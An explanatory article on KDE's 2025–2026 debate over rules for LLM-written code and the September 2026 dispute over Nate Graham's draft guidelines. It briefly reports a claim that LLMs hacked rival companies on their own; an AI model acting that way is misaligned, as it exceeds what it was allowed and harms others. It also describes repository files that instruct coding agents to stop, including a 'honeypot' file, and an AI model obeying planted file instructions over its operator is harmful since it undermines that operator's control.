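# KDE's draft guidelines on LLM use and the dispute of September 2026

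## KDE and its rules on AI-written code before September 2026

KDE is an international community that makes free software, which anyone may use, study, change and pass on. Its best-known product is Plasma, a desktop for Linux that provides the panels, menus, windows and settings people use to work with the computer. KDE celebrated its thirtieth birthday on 14 October 2026 by releasing *Plasma 6.8* (2026).

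A few weeks before that birthday, KDE developer Nate Graham proposed stricter guidelines on code written with large language models (LLMs), and the discussion turned into a public fight. An LLM is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and code and produces both on request. KDE's developers had already been arguing over such rules since May 2025 and had put some on their wiki in March 2026.

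### How KDE is organised

Thousands of volunteers work on KDE, including programmers, artists, translators and documentation writers, according to KDE e.V.'s *Call for proposals* (2026). KDE e.V. is the German association that represents the community legally and handles its money. It also pays for some work, and this call was for an infrastructure engineer.

KDE's programs are separate projects, each with one or more maintainers who review changes to part of the code and decide which to accept. Krita, the painting program, has one, as a user pointed out in the forum thread *Policy on LLM code?*. This arrangement fits a principle in KDE's *Code of Conduct* that those who do the work should make the decisions.

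According to the *Main Page* of KDE's community wiki, the work takes place on invent.kde.org. That site runs GitLab, a program that stores code, keeps its history and lets people discuss changes to it.

### How a change gets into KDE

A user who finds a bug in a KDE program and knows how to fix it can make a copy of the code on invent.kde.org, correct it, check that the program still compiles and runs, and open a merge request, a proposal to add the change to the project. Reviewers then see every line added or removed.

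From here the details differ between projects. At Kaidan, a chat program, reviewers propose improvements. If a proposal is complicated, Kaidan's *CONTRIBUTING.md* tells the reviewer to write the code and offer it to the author as a merge request against the original one. Anyone may approve a change, but a maintainer merges it, and at least one maintainer who did not help write it must review it first.

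KDE's *Commit Policy*, the older rulebook for people who add code, gives a reason to think carefully before merging a change: every other developer then gets it, and it stays in the public history for good. Developers can easily undo a small fix, but undoing a bigger one can be a lot of work.

Review is therefore where a project catches mistakes, and it depends on a few people's time. Graham wrote in spring 2026, in the KDE forum thread *(Sorry to bring up a contentious topic) KDE & AI/LLM policy*, that KDE is "always critically low on code review resources" and that nobody enjoys the job. In April 2026 he counted the previous year's changes to plasma-workspace, the core of Plasma. According to the figures on his blog, six people had made 542 of the 917 changes that came from the thirty most active contributors. Graham saw a healthy diversity of contributors there, and he was counting changes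 written, not reviewed. But the people who know this code well enough to judge a stranger's change probably come from much the same small group.

With an LLM, someone who cannot program can now generate a fix and submit it within minutes, but the maintainer still has to work out what the change does and whether it breaks something elsewhere. Participants in KDE's debates use "AI slop" for low-quality AI output submitted without care or understanding. Code is "vibe-coded" when a person generates it by prompting an AI and accepts it without understanding it. An expert who uses an LLM and checks every line produces neither, which is one reason the rules were hard to write.

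### May 2025: a request for a sign

On 12 May 2025 Akseli Lahtinen, one of the thirty people in Graham's count, wrote to KDE's developers' list under the subject *Disallow or discourage use of "AI" tools* (2025). He said slop was turning up in KDE's projects, bug reports and forums, and people were losing time working out whether long reports were serious. He cited Loupe, the image viewer of the rival desktop GNOME, which had stopped accepting contributions made with generative AI. He asked whether KDE could have some official sign asking people not to bring slop into its spaces.

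Within the hour another contributor, Jin Liu, asked whether this covered GitHub Copilot, which completes code as the programmer types. He guessed that it typed about 70 per cent of his code and commit messages (the notes that go with each change), and said he accepted its suggestions only when they matched what he already had in mind.

Lahtinen replied that, pragmatically, he saw little problem with AI-written code as long as it worked and did not overcomplicate things. His "more idealistic stance" was to ban the tools across KDE because of how unethical they could be and their effect on the environment. The pragmatic view would let reviewers judge a change without considering how it was made, whereas a ban would exclude even good code if the tools had been used to write it. For the time being, Lahtinen wanted only an end to the spam, especially in bug reports.

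Harald Sitter, another developer, doubted that a sign would achieve even that, because people who ignored the code of conduct and the courtesy of not wasting others' time could ignore a sign too. He also had a low opinion of filtering everything through AI detectors.

Over the following week the thread spread to most of the questions that KDE would still be arguing about a year later, including copyright. Christoph Cullmann had received an AI-assisted merge request to syntax-highlighting, KDE's library for colouring code in editors. It did not look broken, and the submitter had put in manual work. Cullmann asked whether he could accept it under the MIT licence, a common free-software licence. Ingo Klöcker answered that, as he understood the lawyers' debate, a work created solely by AI cannot have a copyright, and that he had no idea what followed for the licence. Another participant said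 more firmly that accepting AI-generated code is a legal risk unless someone can verify where it comes from, and that almost nobody who uses the tools could do that.

Graham thought that the result was fine if a contributor skilfully adapted an LLM's output, and that no policy could prevent this anyway. Justin Zobel agreed that nobody could stop people from passing off AI code as their own, but he still wanted KDE to reduce its liability. He suggested a checkbox on which contributors would declare that they had used no AI. Less than half an hour later, Liu replied that Copilot had "definitely" had a part in most of his contributions, and that he did not mind if KDE e.V. removed all of them. This was a fair objection, because a rule aimed at careless strangers would also have applied to a regular contributor who was open about his methods.

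Other developers reported good results. Ilya Bizyaev's team had used AI models, with careful manual review, to modernise the website of KDE's Russian community, which it would not otherwise have had time to do. Felix Ernst, by contrast, raised the idea of promoting Plasma as "free of AI", even if that were not entirely true, and Mark Penner liked the general idea. An opponent replied that this would force maintainers to remove AI features such as the completion plugins in the text editor Kate, and would cause conflict in the community.

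Jakob Petsovits asked everyone to stop arguing about "AI" as one thing. He argued that licensing, the quality of contributions, wasted time and the use of computing power were separate concerns, and that using one word for them all could drive away valued contributors. Juraj Oravec thought KDE's Commit Policy already answered the question with two rules, which tell contributors to think twice before committing and not to commit code they don't understand.

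### November 2025: the "Super Simple AI Policy"

Six months later, someone asked KDE's promotion team what the community's policy on AI was, and the team did not know how to answer. That prompted Lahtinen to write *Super Simple AI Policy proposal* (2025), modelled on the policy of Mesa, a project that makes free graphics drivers. He meant it for newcomers and people who do not program, and thought most of it would be common sense to developers.

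Under the draft, contributors were always responsible for their changes, whether they had written the code, generated it with an LLM, received it from someone else or copied it from the internet. They had to try their best to understand what each change did and be able to justify it. The same standard applied if they used a tool to help them understand or justify the change. The draft did not reflect Lahtinen's idealistic view, although he said he had never used LLM tools and had no interest in them.

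Sitter approved the draft within the hour, except for the sentence on attribution, which he found unclear. He argued that he should be free to credit clazy, a program that checks code for errors, if he wanted to. Lahtinen conceded the point.

Vlad Zahorodnii, the most active contributor in Graham's count, had more serious doubts. He wrote that using someone else's code requires a licence, and that KDE should not tell people that copying from the internet is all right. He saw some merit in several legal theories about LLM output. The model may be a clever autocomplete whose output belongs to the people whose work went into it. Typing a request may take too little creative effort to earn a copyright, in which case the output would be in the public domain or belong to the company that runs the model. Or the output may differ enough from its sources to count as transformed. His advice was to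 "sit it out" and see where the law ended up.

Lahtinen could accept that, but asked what KDE should tell people in the meantime. Zahorodnii agreed that maintainers should reject a merge request if its author does not understand it at all, though he expected authors to try to get around this, since they could have an LLM answer the reviewer's questions. He did not want KDE to take a position for or against AI, and thought some vague guidelines would be enough, "nothing strict". Lahtinen liked the idea of a guideline for maintainers instead of a policy, and Sitter named the part of the wiki where it should go.

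This settled the status of the rules within a few messages. When Sitter first read the draft, he suggested putting it among KDE's policies, perhaps in the Commit Policy itself. Everyone with a KDE developer account is expected to follow these policies, according to KDE's *Policies* page. Nine hours later, he pointed Lahtinen to the section for guidelines and how-tos instead.

### The March guidelines

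Lahtinen returned to the thread on 14 March 2026 with a link to a wiki page, "Maintainers and Contributions". He wrote that he had not expected it to go public yet, but that he welcomed comments and further guidelines.

The most important clause is "You're responsible for what you commit", which keeps the core of the November draft. In April a participant in the forum thread explained how it would apply to LLMs: contributors who believe that nobody can check generated code for copied material should not submit any, while those who believe it can be checked may submit it and are responsible for it. The participant added that people have always been able to copy code into a merge request by hand, and that KDE does not check for that either.

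Under "Check the licenses", the page also left the legal question to the contributor. Chris Rizzitello asked whether it should add that LLM-generated code has an unknown licence, if any licence applies at all. Lahtinen offered to link proper legal documents if someone could find them, so that people could judge for themselves. But an ordinary contributor has little to judge by. One critic on the forum objected that checking an LLM's output is essentially impossible without the whole training set.

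Liu read another clause, headed "Be patient", as a real requirement for contributors, like the clause on licences, but he was unsure whether "Avoid proprietary tools" was one too. He asked whether KDE wanted people to give up JetBrains editors, which are proprietary but partly free of charge, or whether the clause applied only when a contribution would force a proprietary tool on others. Lahtinen explained that he had meant a preference for open tools, and reworded the section the next day.

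Albert Astals Cid thought it still needed a rewrite and proposed distinguishing between required and personal tools. Tools that everyone has to use must be free software, with exceptions such as Microsoft's compiler on Windows. People may use what they like on their own computers, provided the tool places no restrictions on its output. So a developer may scan code with Coverity, a proprietary checker, but may not add a Photoshop file to the project as an application's icon, because anyone who wanted to change the icon would then need Photoshop. Lahtinen adopted this on 18 March, and the heading became "Prefer FOSS tools when you can" (FOSS is free and open-source software). Under this distinction, a contributor may use a proprietary coding assistant on their own machine as long as its terms don't restrict the output.

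By July the page also had a section called "Artificial Intelligence Tools". Zahorodnii linked to it on the mailing list of Qt, the toolkit KDE uses to build its programs, during a discussion of how to mark AI-assisted changes. The Linux kernel's developers recommend an "Assisted-by" tag, a line in the commit message that names the AI tool. According to Zahorodnii, KDE's position was that such tags act more like an advertisement, and that nobody credits a text editor this way. On the same day Cullmann quoted the rule "Authorship is for humans, not tools" on KDE's own list, in *Commit sigining and message policy* (2026). Under this rule, contributors must not list a code assistant as an author, or as a co-author in a tag.

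Lahtinen thought it was fine to mention an AI tool in the merge request, but not in the commit message. He also asked people to write their own descriptions, because the tools' long texts led readers to skim past the important parts.

### What a maintainer could point to in summer 2026

In July 2026, KDE's rules gave some support to maintainers who had doubts about a merge request. The Commit Policy told developers not to commit code they did not understand, to take responsibility for what their changes broke, and not to push a change through when others disagreed. The March guidelines made contributors responsible for their code, whatever its origin. Each project could also set its own policy. Benson Muite, who was preparing to bring the Mankala project into KDE, had found that a number of KDE projects refused AI-generated code, mostly over licensing and ethics, while others accepted it.

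KDE had settled how to credit an LLM but had no project-wide rule on whether contributors could use one to write code. The day after Cullmann quoted the clause on authorship, Muite replied that KDE had no policy on generative AI for programming and, as he understood it, no consensus either. The rule on tags also didn't help users who, as Muite pointed out, might want to know which programs contained AI-written code so they could avoid them.

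The older rules were also poorly suited to dealing with slop. The Commit Policy applies to people with developer accounts, but a stranger can open a merge request without one. Because the policy forbids committing code one does not understand, a maintainer has to understand the stranger's code before merging it. Maintainers could refuse code that failed or that its author could not explain. A participant in the forum thread said that KDE already rejected most such merge requests and concluded that the system was working. But maintainers still had to read the code and question its author to find out whether the author could explain it.

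Later that summer, a developer asked on a KDE mailing list what to do about a flood of slop merge requests. Graham (2026) recalled in *KDE and AI, and you, and me* that everyone agreed they did not want these requests, but they were less sure how to handle the people who sent them. Several wanted an official policy so that each maintainer would not have to decide alone what to do.

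## What happened in September 2026

Nate Graham took on the job of writing that policy and proposed a first draft of the guidelines on the mailing list. In it, he made clear that KDE did not want slop merge requests and that maintainers could ignore or close them. By his account, the draft had a "generally positive reception". Another developer asked him to continue the work somewhere "more modern and capable" than a mailing list, but Graham got busy and did not, and nothing more happened for several weeks.

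He gave no dates. On 23 September he wrote that the thread had taken place "several weeks" earlier and that another "several weeks" had passed between the draft and the row over Akademy, so the thread and the draft probably both date from August. Cullmann had quoted KDE's rule on authorship in a separate July thread about crediting AI tools. In that thread, Muite brought up a commit that added a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, and whose message credited the assistant with generating it. Another developer, Albert Vaca Cintora, thought the example was fine and appreciated it when people named the agent they had used in the description of a merge request.

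The account of what happened on the list in August comes only from Graham, whose proposal was under discussion. He wrote it at the end of a bad week. The phrase "generally positive reception" may also leave out objections that a longer discussion would have raised.

### The Akademy talk

Akademy 2026 opened at Graz University of Technology on Saturday 19 September. The organisers had accepted a talk for Sunday at 13:30 by Eva Brucherseifer and Jan Mühlig, who had been prominent in KDE about twenty years earlier and had run a large usability study of its desktop in 2003. *What would it take?* (Brucherseifer and Mühlig, 2026) proposed "a lovable, sovereign, AI-native KDE", a desktop that would arrange itself around a personal AI model of each user.

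People online noticed the talk before the speakers gave it, and Graham traces the first "drama" to that discovery. On Saturday evening, Pixel Magazine's *KDE faz 30 anos e debate-se um desktop nativo de IA* (2026) told its Portuguese readers that KDE had a controversy scheduled for the weekend. The magazine expected the proposal to divide the room, and saw reason for alarm about privacy and weariness with buzzwords. The article supports Graham's account at least in showing that people expected a fight before anyone had heard the talk.

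The talk went ahead on Sunday, according to the date on Mühlig's recording of *What would it take?* (2026). On Monday morning the French technology site Clubic covered the proposal, which the speakers called Kadai. In *KDE fête ses 30 ans et présente un bureau Linux sur mesure*, Belfiore (2026) explained that nothing about it was official and that it was likely to be divisive. But the headline named KDE itself as presenting the new desktop, so someone who read only the headline would have thought KDE had announced a product. In fact, two speakers had described an idea at KDE's conference.

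The audience in Graz was apparently not keen either. Graham, who was at the conference, wrote that the talk met "a fairly chilly reception", but he had heard this from others. He was there with his own project to improve KDE's documentation, which the community had just voted in as one of its three new goals. A workshop on the AI proposal followed on Monday 21 September, and he described its reception as chilly too.

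### The second draft and its disputed date

Graham says that later on Monday he realised the topic was not going away and put a second draft of his guidelines on invent.kde.org. He filed it under plasma-workspace as a work item, GitLab's name for an entry where people track and discuss a task. The draft would have let contributors use LLMs for code they fully understood and barred vibe-coded submissions.

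*KDE et l'IA* (2026), published by the French site Goodtech, says instead that Graham submitted the proposal on 19 September. If so, the draft was public before the talk, and neither the talk nor the workshop can have prompted it.

Graham's date is more likely. He opened the draft and wrote about it only two days later, and his reason for opening it makes sense only after the workshop. Goodtech gives the date of the conference's first day, which would be an easy mistake. Still, Graham wrote that he had "re-opened" a second draft, so there may have been an earlier entry on the site whose creation date Goodtech copied. The work item would settle the matter, but KDE has since hidden it, so readers can't use it to check the date, although Graham introduced the list of events as "verifiable".

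Some of the coverage also left out the first draft. On 26 September, Slashdot reported in *KDE and GNOME Developers Ponder How to Handle AI-Generated Contributions* (2026) that the talk had led Graham to open a discussion about restricting LLM-assisted contributions. That fairly describes the second draft, but Graham had proposed restrictions weeks earlier in response to maintainers' complaints about slop, and he put that reason in bold in his post. A reader who knew only Slashdot's version could easily mistake the guidelines for a reaction to the AI-native desktop, or even a first step towards it.

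### The quarrel, the lock and the two bans

KDE contributors began to discuss the second draft. Then, according to Graham, two people whom no KDE contributor knew turned up and started fighting with each other about the morality of AI, which was not the subject of the guidelines. One tried to discredit the other by bringing up their Twitter posts.

Accounts differ on how the discussion had gone until then. Mills (2026), in *KDE AI Policy Thread Locked After Outsiders Banned*, described the early replies as broadly constructive and mostly about wording. Goodtech described an immediate explosion, in which many contributors objected to any rule that would legitimise the companies' models, while experienced engineers pointed out that nobody could prove where a five-line function had come from. It also mentioned a growing number of protests from users outside the project.

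Mills's article appeared after Graham's post and follows it closely, so it adds little independent support. Goodtech published about fourteen hours before Graham, so it cannot have relied on his post. Its language is excitable (it calls the opposition unprecedented), but its report is a reason to doubt that the two strangers were the only people who made the dispute heated.

KDE responded by locking the comments. Graham explained that GitLab lets a project either restrict comments to its own developers or hide the discussion entirely. The lock was the milder option, since everyone could still read the draft and KDE's developers could still work on it, but it stopped all other users from commenting, including those who had behaved well. According to Goodtech, Graham closed the thread himself on 21 September, and the site's headline quoted an appeal to take 24 hours to calm down.

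The public could comment on the second draft for about two days by Goodtech's dates, or for less than a day if Goodtech is right about the lock and Graham is right about the opening. The first draft had been on the mailing list for weeks.

KDE first banned the person who had exposed the other person's posts. It later banned the second person for conduct outside KDE, after someone had verified that person's identity. By Graham's account, only the first ban was a response to conduct in the thread, although Mills wrote that KDE had banned both people for derailing the discussion.

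### The petition and the press

KDE for People is a website with a petition asking KDE to ban generative AI. According to Graham, it launched after the bans and before the removal of the draft, which means between 21 and 23 September. He attributed the site to "someone else outside of KDE". Wallen's Linux Magazine article, *KDE for People Initiative Calls for AI Ban in Plasma*, introduced the group as a new community of KDE. Both descriptions can be true if the community includes people who use KDE's software without working on it.

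Graham looked through the signatures, found one person he knew, and concluded that almost none of the signatories were known KDE contributors. He is well placed to judge this for Plasma, where he is among the most active developers, but he is unlikely to know every KDE translator and artist by name.

Free-software projects' rules on AI were already in the news when the press picked up the story. At the end of August, Slashdot had covered a decision by Debian, a Linux distribution, to let its contributors use generative AI responsibly. By the morning of 23 September, the KDE dispute had spread to GNOME. In *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, the GNOME developer Petridis (2026) used the dispute as an occasion to propose rules for his own project. He began by noting that KDE was in the news over a "controversial proposal", then argued that other projects' existing policies overlooked their purpose,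 which was to shape social norms.

Graham complained that the coverage had "varying levels of accuracy" but gave no examples. Clubic's headline was inaccurate, as was the summary of Mills's article, which mentions "contributor bans" although neither of the banned people was a contributor.

### The removal of the draft

Soon after Graham closed the thread to comments, KDE took the draft down and hid the whole topic. Only Mills dates the removal, to 23 September, and the other evidence fits. Early that morning, Goodtech was still linking to the thread and describing it as closed to comments. By 19:54 UTC, when Graham published his post, the draft was gone. He did not say who removed it or why the lock had not been enough.

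Mills wrote that KDE had deleted the thread. Graham described it as hidden, which is probably more accurate, since hiding is the second of the two tools he mentioned. If so, KDE could restore it. For now, people who want to know what the draft said have to rely on those who read it while it was up, and KDE's developers no longer have the thread where they had begun to comment on it.

### Graham's apology

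Graham's post of 23 September, *KDE and AI, and you, and me*, begins with an apology for having "accidentally triggered" an online storm. He left the comments open but asked people to read the whole post before commenting.

On 11 August, Graham had published a post about handling personal criticism, based on *Star Wars: Armada*, a tabletop game in which players protect their spaceships with defence tokens. One token lets a ship return fire, which is satisfying but prevents no damage. Graham recommended others, including "contain", by which he meant keeping a conflict among the people involved and away from the wider organisation, let alone the media. He ended the post by congratulating KDE on how well its people already did this. Six weeks later, his own proposal was the subject of a public fight, and he wrote that he felt "pretty bad" about it after giving that advice.

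He apologised for his role in creating the controversy, but not for wanting the guidelines. He seemed exasperated that people who disapprove of LLMs had stopped a draft that would have tightened KDE's rules on LLM use. He said that people mostly from outside KDE had "derailed" the attempt. He would take more care to avoid drama if he tried again, and if someone else wanted to try, he would help them avoid it too.

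Much of the rest is an attempt to calm both camps. Graham does not use LLMs to automate his own work. He listed more than a dozen harms he associates with them, from unclear code licensing to the price of computer hardware, and said he shared these concerns. He also thought experts could use the tools well. He admitted he did not know what to do about a technology with all these properties, and that this scared him.

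For the next attempt, whoever makes it, he asked readers not to derail it or turn it into a fight about AI in general, and not to "burn each other to the ground". He also asked them not to publish anyone's private details, send hate mail or try to get anyone fired. He did not say whether anybody had done any of these last three things in September.

### The rumours about money

In the post, Graham also denied social media rumours about payments to KDE from David Heinemeier Hansson (DHH), creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, and Omarchy, the Linux distribution Hansson started. Graham said that neither KDE e.V. nor he, personally or through his business, had taken money from either.

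Graham is chief executive of the business, Techpaladin Software, which does paid work on KDE's programs. For example, Kubuntu Focus, which sells computers with KDE's desktop, is paying it to fix bugs in Plasma 6.6 for three years. Graham had disclosed both facts on his blog before the dispute. A developer who proposes rules for a community while his company earns money from its software can expect questions about his backers, so it made sense for him to answer for the company as well as himself.

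People could have connected the rumour with a payment KDE e.V. had accepted from Framework. Framework makes repairable laptops and had once had limited ties to DHH and Omarchy. Graham wrote that the association had first verified that Framework had cut those ties. This was also a year earlier, before Omarchy received a very large sum from backers Graham dislikes.

He described Omarchy as "radioactive" in KDE and the communities around it. The feeling was not new in at least one of them, GNOME. In November 2025 Petridis had published a post about the distribution on his GNOME blog, titled "DHH and Omarchy: Midlife crisis". Graham published no accounts to support his denials, so they rest on his word. But he voluntarily disclosed the payment from Framework, which he would have had little reason to do if he were hiding something.

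A different kind of rumour concerned KDE's direction. Graham wrote that the speakers at Akademy had been important to KDE "in decades past" but had contributed nothing recently apart from the talk. He said that their idea did not reflect where KDE or Plasma was going, that he did not think it ever would, and that people alarmed by it could safely ignore it.

### What he changed afterwards

The first version of the post was harsher on KDE's critics. It said that one of the two outsiders had "doxxed" the other, which usually means publishing a person's private details, such as a home address. It also said that the founder of KDE for People had tried to "brigade" KDE, meaning to send a crowd to overwhelm it.

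Graham edited the post on the night he published it, but a version last changed at 23:16 UTC still contained "doxxed" and "brigade". He soon replaced "doxxed" with "exposed", adding that people had told him this was not really what doxxing meant, and "brigade" with "pressure", noting that others had convinced him the original word was too strong. He must have made the second change by 26 September, when Slashdot quoted the sentence with "pressure" in it.

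The corrections matter because both words are accusations of serious misconduct. Bringing up a person's Twitter posts to win an argument is unpleasant, but it doesn't necessarily reveal where they live. Setting up a petition is an ordinary way of trying to persuade an organisation. Graham marked both edits openly, left the order of events unchanged, and kept the sentence about outsiders derailing the process.

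Two other additions have no such note. One explains that GitLab offers only two tools for an unruly discussion, and it reads like a reply to people who had objected to the lock. The other is a new item in his list of harms, which says that LLMs had been caught hacking rival companies on their own.

### From October to December 2026

There is no public sign that KDE took further steps on LLM rules between the removal of the draft and 5 December 2026. The press reported no third draft, no vote and no decision by KDE e.V. A small change to a wiki page or a discussion on a KDE mailing list could have gone unreported, as the March guidelines largely did at first.

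On 23 September Goodtech had reported that KDE was thinking of limiting future debates on the subject to accredited maintainers. Graham did not mention such a plan, and nothing more came of it in public. Three days later Mills wrote that the fate of the draft depended on the community's "next governance step", but did not say what that step would be.

Graham had offered to help with another attempt, but by 1 December he had not published a follow-up in the blog category that contained his September post. Other work at KDE continued. On 5 December, the newest entry on Planet KDE, which collects contributors' blogs, was Volker Krause's report on four months of improvements to Itinerary, a travel app.

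As far as outsiders can tell, KDE still has no official policy telling maintainers they may close a slop merge request unread, just as it had none in the summer.

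## Graham's draft and the case for restricting AI-written code

Graham's draft guidelines would have let people use LLMs on KDE's code as long as reviewers had no reason to notice that they had. He wanted to spare maintainers low-quality AI output without driving away skilled developers who use the tools. Critics replied that any rule describing acceptable AI-written code would make such code respectable.

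### What the two drafts contained

The first draft is known only from Graham's one-line summary, according to which maintainers could ignore or close slop merge requests. Permission to ignore them was the bolder part, because maintainers could always close a bad merge request but were normally expected, as a courtesy, to explain why, which takes time.

The second draft's clauses are known only from secondhand reports. Goodtech described them while the text was still public, and Mills after KDE had hidden it. Both report that the draft required contributors to understand their code, required the code to pass for human work, and barred contributors from having an AI write their commit messages. The clauses on the Assisted-by tag and autonomous agents appear only in Goodtech's report. Only Mills mentions a ban on AI-written text in merge requests and review replies, or the phrase "don't be lazy",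 which he presents as Graham's core principle.

The duty to understand the code protects the reviewer. If a reviewer asks why an odd line is there and the author doesn't know, the reviewer has to work it out alone, and so does whoever repairs the code five years later. The Rust Compiler Development Guide's *Writing code with LLMs* lists lack of understanding and overwhelming volume as the two main risks of LLM-written code.

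The two reports differ slightly on how good the LLM-generated code had to be. In Goodtech's version it had to be indistinguishable from expert human work, while in Mills's it only had to be indistinguishable from human-written code. The difference matters a lot for beginners, whose handwritten code is often clumsy. Reviewers tolerate that because they are teaching someone who may stay. Under Mills's version, a beginner could have submitted equally clumsy code from an LLM, which a reviewer could have rejected under Goodtech's.

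Goodtech's version is probably the accurate one. It also fits Graham's post of the same day, in which he defended LLM use by "capable people with decades of experience" whose finished product is identical to what they would have made by hand.

According to Mills, the ban on AI-written messages rested on the view that people should discuss a change with other people. The ban would also have dealt with Zahorodnii's worry that authors could let an LLM answer the reviewer's questions. The Rust guide has the same ban, with the explanation "We want to hear from you, not from your agent."

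Neither Goodtech nor Mills mentions an exception for contributors who write little English and use an LLM to translate. If the draft had none, that would have been a serious omission for an international community. The *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* of Fedora, a Linux distribution, lets contributors use a tool to correct their grammar or make their wording clearer without disclosing it.

According to Goodtech, the draft rejected the Assisted-by tag as free advertising for the big companies behind closed models. On Qt's mailing list in July, Joerg Bornemann gave a better reason to leave the tag out. He thought such a disclaimer would give developers an excuse for not fully understanding or owning the generated code. His argument fits the rest of the draft, which makes contributors responsible for every line they submit.

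On the same list, Shawn Rutledge defended disclosure as a matter of honesty. He added that developers who later trace a bug might find it useful to know which version of a model wrote the line, since each version may have its typical mistakes. Fedora requires contributors to disclose AI use when a significant part of their work comes unchanged from a tool, and recommends the Assisted-by tag for this. KDE would have been unusual in refusing the tag, but the Linux kernel's developers, whose example Rutledge relied on, have since begun to reconsider disclosure too. In October 2026 some of them proposed dropping the requirement, according to s3nnet's *Linus Torvalds lehnt Verbote für KI-gestützte Programmierung ab*.

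The last clause was written for coding agents, which are programs that use an LLM to carry out a task step by step. An agent reads a project's files as it works, so a project can leave instructions for it there. Goodtech quotes the draft's instruction in French. It translates roughly as "Do not continue", followed by an order to refer the operator to the policy and to KDE's donation page. The mention of donations makes sense if people who pay to run an agent on KDE's bugs want to help KDE, since the same money could help pay a developer.

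Developers of QGIS, a free mapping program, had discussed a more covert version in June. In the thread *Tightening AI submission policy?* (Sutton, 2026), Ludovico Toscano said the terminal program Ghostty used a file that agents read for instructions as a "honeypot" to trap bots and vibe coders. KDE's notice would have been open about its purpose. Both work only on agents that read the file and obey it. KDE's notice would also have had to distinguish agents running on their own from those supervised by experienced developers, whom the draft allowed to use LLMs, because both kinds would have read the same order to stop.

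### Whether the draft would have tightened the rules

Graham said his proposal would have tightened KDE's rules on LLMs. The table compares what is known of the second draft with the March guidelines, the Commit Policy and the practice that had developed around them.

| Subject | Before the draft | Under the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the code | Developers must not commit code they do not understand | All contributors must fully understand the code they submit |
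| Standard for AI-assisted code | Maintainers may refuse code that fails or that its author cannot explain | The code must also be indistinguishable from expert human work |
| Messages to reviewers | Lahtinen asked people to write their own descriptions | No AI-written merge requests, commit messages or review replies |
| Naming the tool in a commit | KDE treats such tags as advertising | No Assisted-by tag |
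| Autonomous agents | No known rule | Agents must stop and refer their operator to the policy |

His claim holds for every row except the one on tags, where the draft repeated KDE's existing position. The change in the first row is bigger than it looks, because the Commit Policy, which Oravec had cited in May 2025, put the duty on the maintainer who merges a stranger's code, and the draft would have extended it to the stranger. The draft was also more demanding than Lahtinen's proposal of November 2025, which only required contributors to try their best to understand their changes.

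Some KDE projects refused AI-generated code altogether, and they could probably have kept their bans under the draft. Neither Goodtech nor Mills reports that the draft overrode such bans, and doing so would have gone against KDE's habit of leaving decisions to the people who do the work. An override is the one way the draft could have loosened the rules, because those projects would then have had to consider AI-generated code.

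It is less clear how binding the text would have been. Graham called it both a set of guidelines and a "compromise policy", and the notice to agents referred to "this policy". In KDE a policy carries more weight than a guideline, but the difference hardly matters for Graham's main purpose, which was to give maintainers a page to link to when closing a stranger's merge request.

LibreOffice, the free office suite, later tightened its rules on LLMs while still permitting their use, as Graham said his draft would have done. In *Updated (and more restrictive) policy for LLM usage in LibreOffice development*, Saunders (2026) announced the stricter rules on 24 November but said the project did not want to reject valuable code just because someone had used an LLM at one point. He added that a project of that size could not avoid the influence of AI coding tools, because even the compilers it depends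 on contain AI-assisted code.

### How Graham's reasons developed

Graham had expressed the idea behind the draft in May 2025. He told KDE's developers that he could tell someone had used AI only when the result was bad, and that the person had then wasted people's time and some of the planet's resources. He thought skilfully adapted output was fine.

Graham pointed to an existing rule. KDE e.V. reimburses people for going to events and expects a blog post afterwards, but it does not accept posts "obviously written by AI". He wanted to extend this rule to bug reports and email.

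The suggestion pleased both sides of KDE's long argument about AI, which few proposals have done. Lahtinen, who would ideally have preferred a ban on the tools, wrote that he hoped KDE would just follow this rule. Liu, who had Copilot type most of his code, was also fine with it and paraphrased it as "not obviously sub-human level". Graham therefore had some reason to expect that a draft built on the same test would please both sides again.

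The idea that maintainers could close contributions that were "obviously AI" came up in spring 2026, in the discussion *(Sorry to bring up a contentious topic) KDE & AI/LLM policy*. One participant had argued against a ban because code a skilled user produces with an LLM looks exactly like hand-written code. Another argued that if KDE accepted LLM contributions at all, they should always meet that standard, and maintainers could close those that didn't "on sight". Graham proposed almost the same rule in September, although he has not said that he took it from that discussion.

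In 2025 he had judged the result, but in his September post he also worried about the user. He wrote that irresponsible use seriously harms beginners' learning, their relationships with other people and how they feel. He said the purpose of any future guidelines would be to restrict "inexpert usage", so that KDE would receive fewer of the slop merge requests that were "burning people out".

He also explained why he did not go further. He wrote that LLMs are powerful, useful, dangerous in the wrong hands, full of bad side effects for everyone else, and available worldwide at almost no cost. He compared them to 100 billion toaster-sized nuclear reactors dropped from the sky. For him, the low cost is the deciding factor. If anyone can have an LLM, KDE cannot keep contributors from using them, but it can set terms for what they submit.

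Graham's proposed rules address only some of the harms he listed. Most clauses deal with the large number of bad merge requests. The ban on AI-written messages may help people practise communicating, and leaving out the tag gives the companies slightly less publicity. But the draft as reported would have done nothing about training data, electricity or hardware prices. Those concerns apply to an expert's flawless patch as much as to a beginner's poor one, since both come from models trained on the same data in the same data centres.

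Goodtech and Mills also didn't report a clause on copyright, which is KDE's responsibility. Zobel had said in a 2025 reply to Graham that even skilfully adapted AI output may still contain code that KDE's licences don't allow. If contributors rewrote it from scratch, the code would be their own, but Zobel thought people who use AI were unlikely to do so. A test based on how code looks cannot detect this problem, since code copied from an expert looks like expert work.

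### Why maintainers wanted a written rule

The best argument for the draft is that it would give maintainers a rule to cite when they reject AI-written code. Linebender, a group that develops graphics software in Rust, says in its policy on LLM contributions that such submissions contain mistakes that are hard to track down, yet look like the work of someone who has tried hard. Maintainers therefore feel pressure to give the submitter the benefit of the doubt, and end up writing more careful feedback than the submission deserves. Linebender still chose not to ban LLMs, because agents can produce high-quality code.

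Without a written rule, a maintainer has to justify each refusal personally to a stranger who may argue back, possibly with an LLM's help. In *Floating an idea* (April 2026), a participant on the QGIS developers' list argued that some people who submit slop may not realise that it is slop or that it does harm. Once a project has a clear page on the subject, a maintainer could close the request with a link to it, and the submitter would learn what was wrong without anyone having to write the explanation again.

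Sitter objected in May 2025 that people who ignore the code of conduct would ignore a posted rule too. He was probably right that a rule would not stop careless strangers from submitting. But Graham's rule would have been useful even if no stranger read it, because it told maintainers what they were allowed to do. A volunteer could close a merge request after two minutes, knowing that the community had agreed to this, instead of spending the evening on it.

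This benefit depends on how quickly a maintainer can recognise slop. A change that is plainly machine-made and doesn't compile is easy to close. One that looks tidy but hides a subtle mistake still needs a full review under Graham's rule, and Linebender finds such changes very burdensome. The draft would have helped most with the crudest submissions, and that help would have been worthwhile if KDE was receiving a flood of them.

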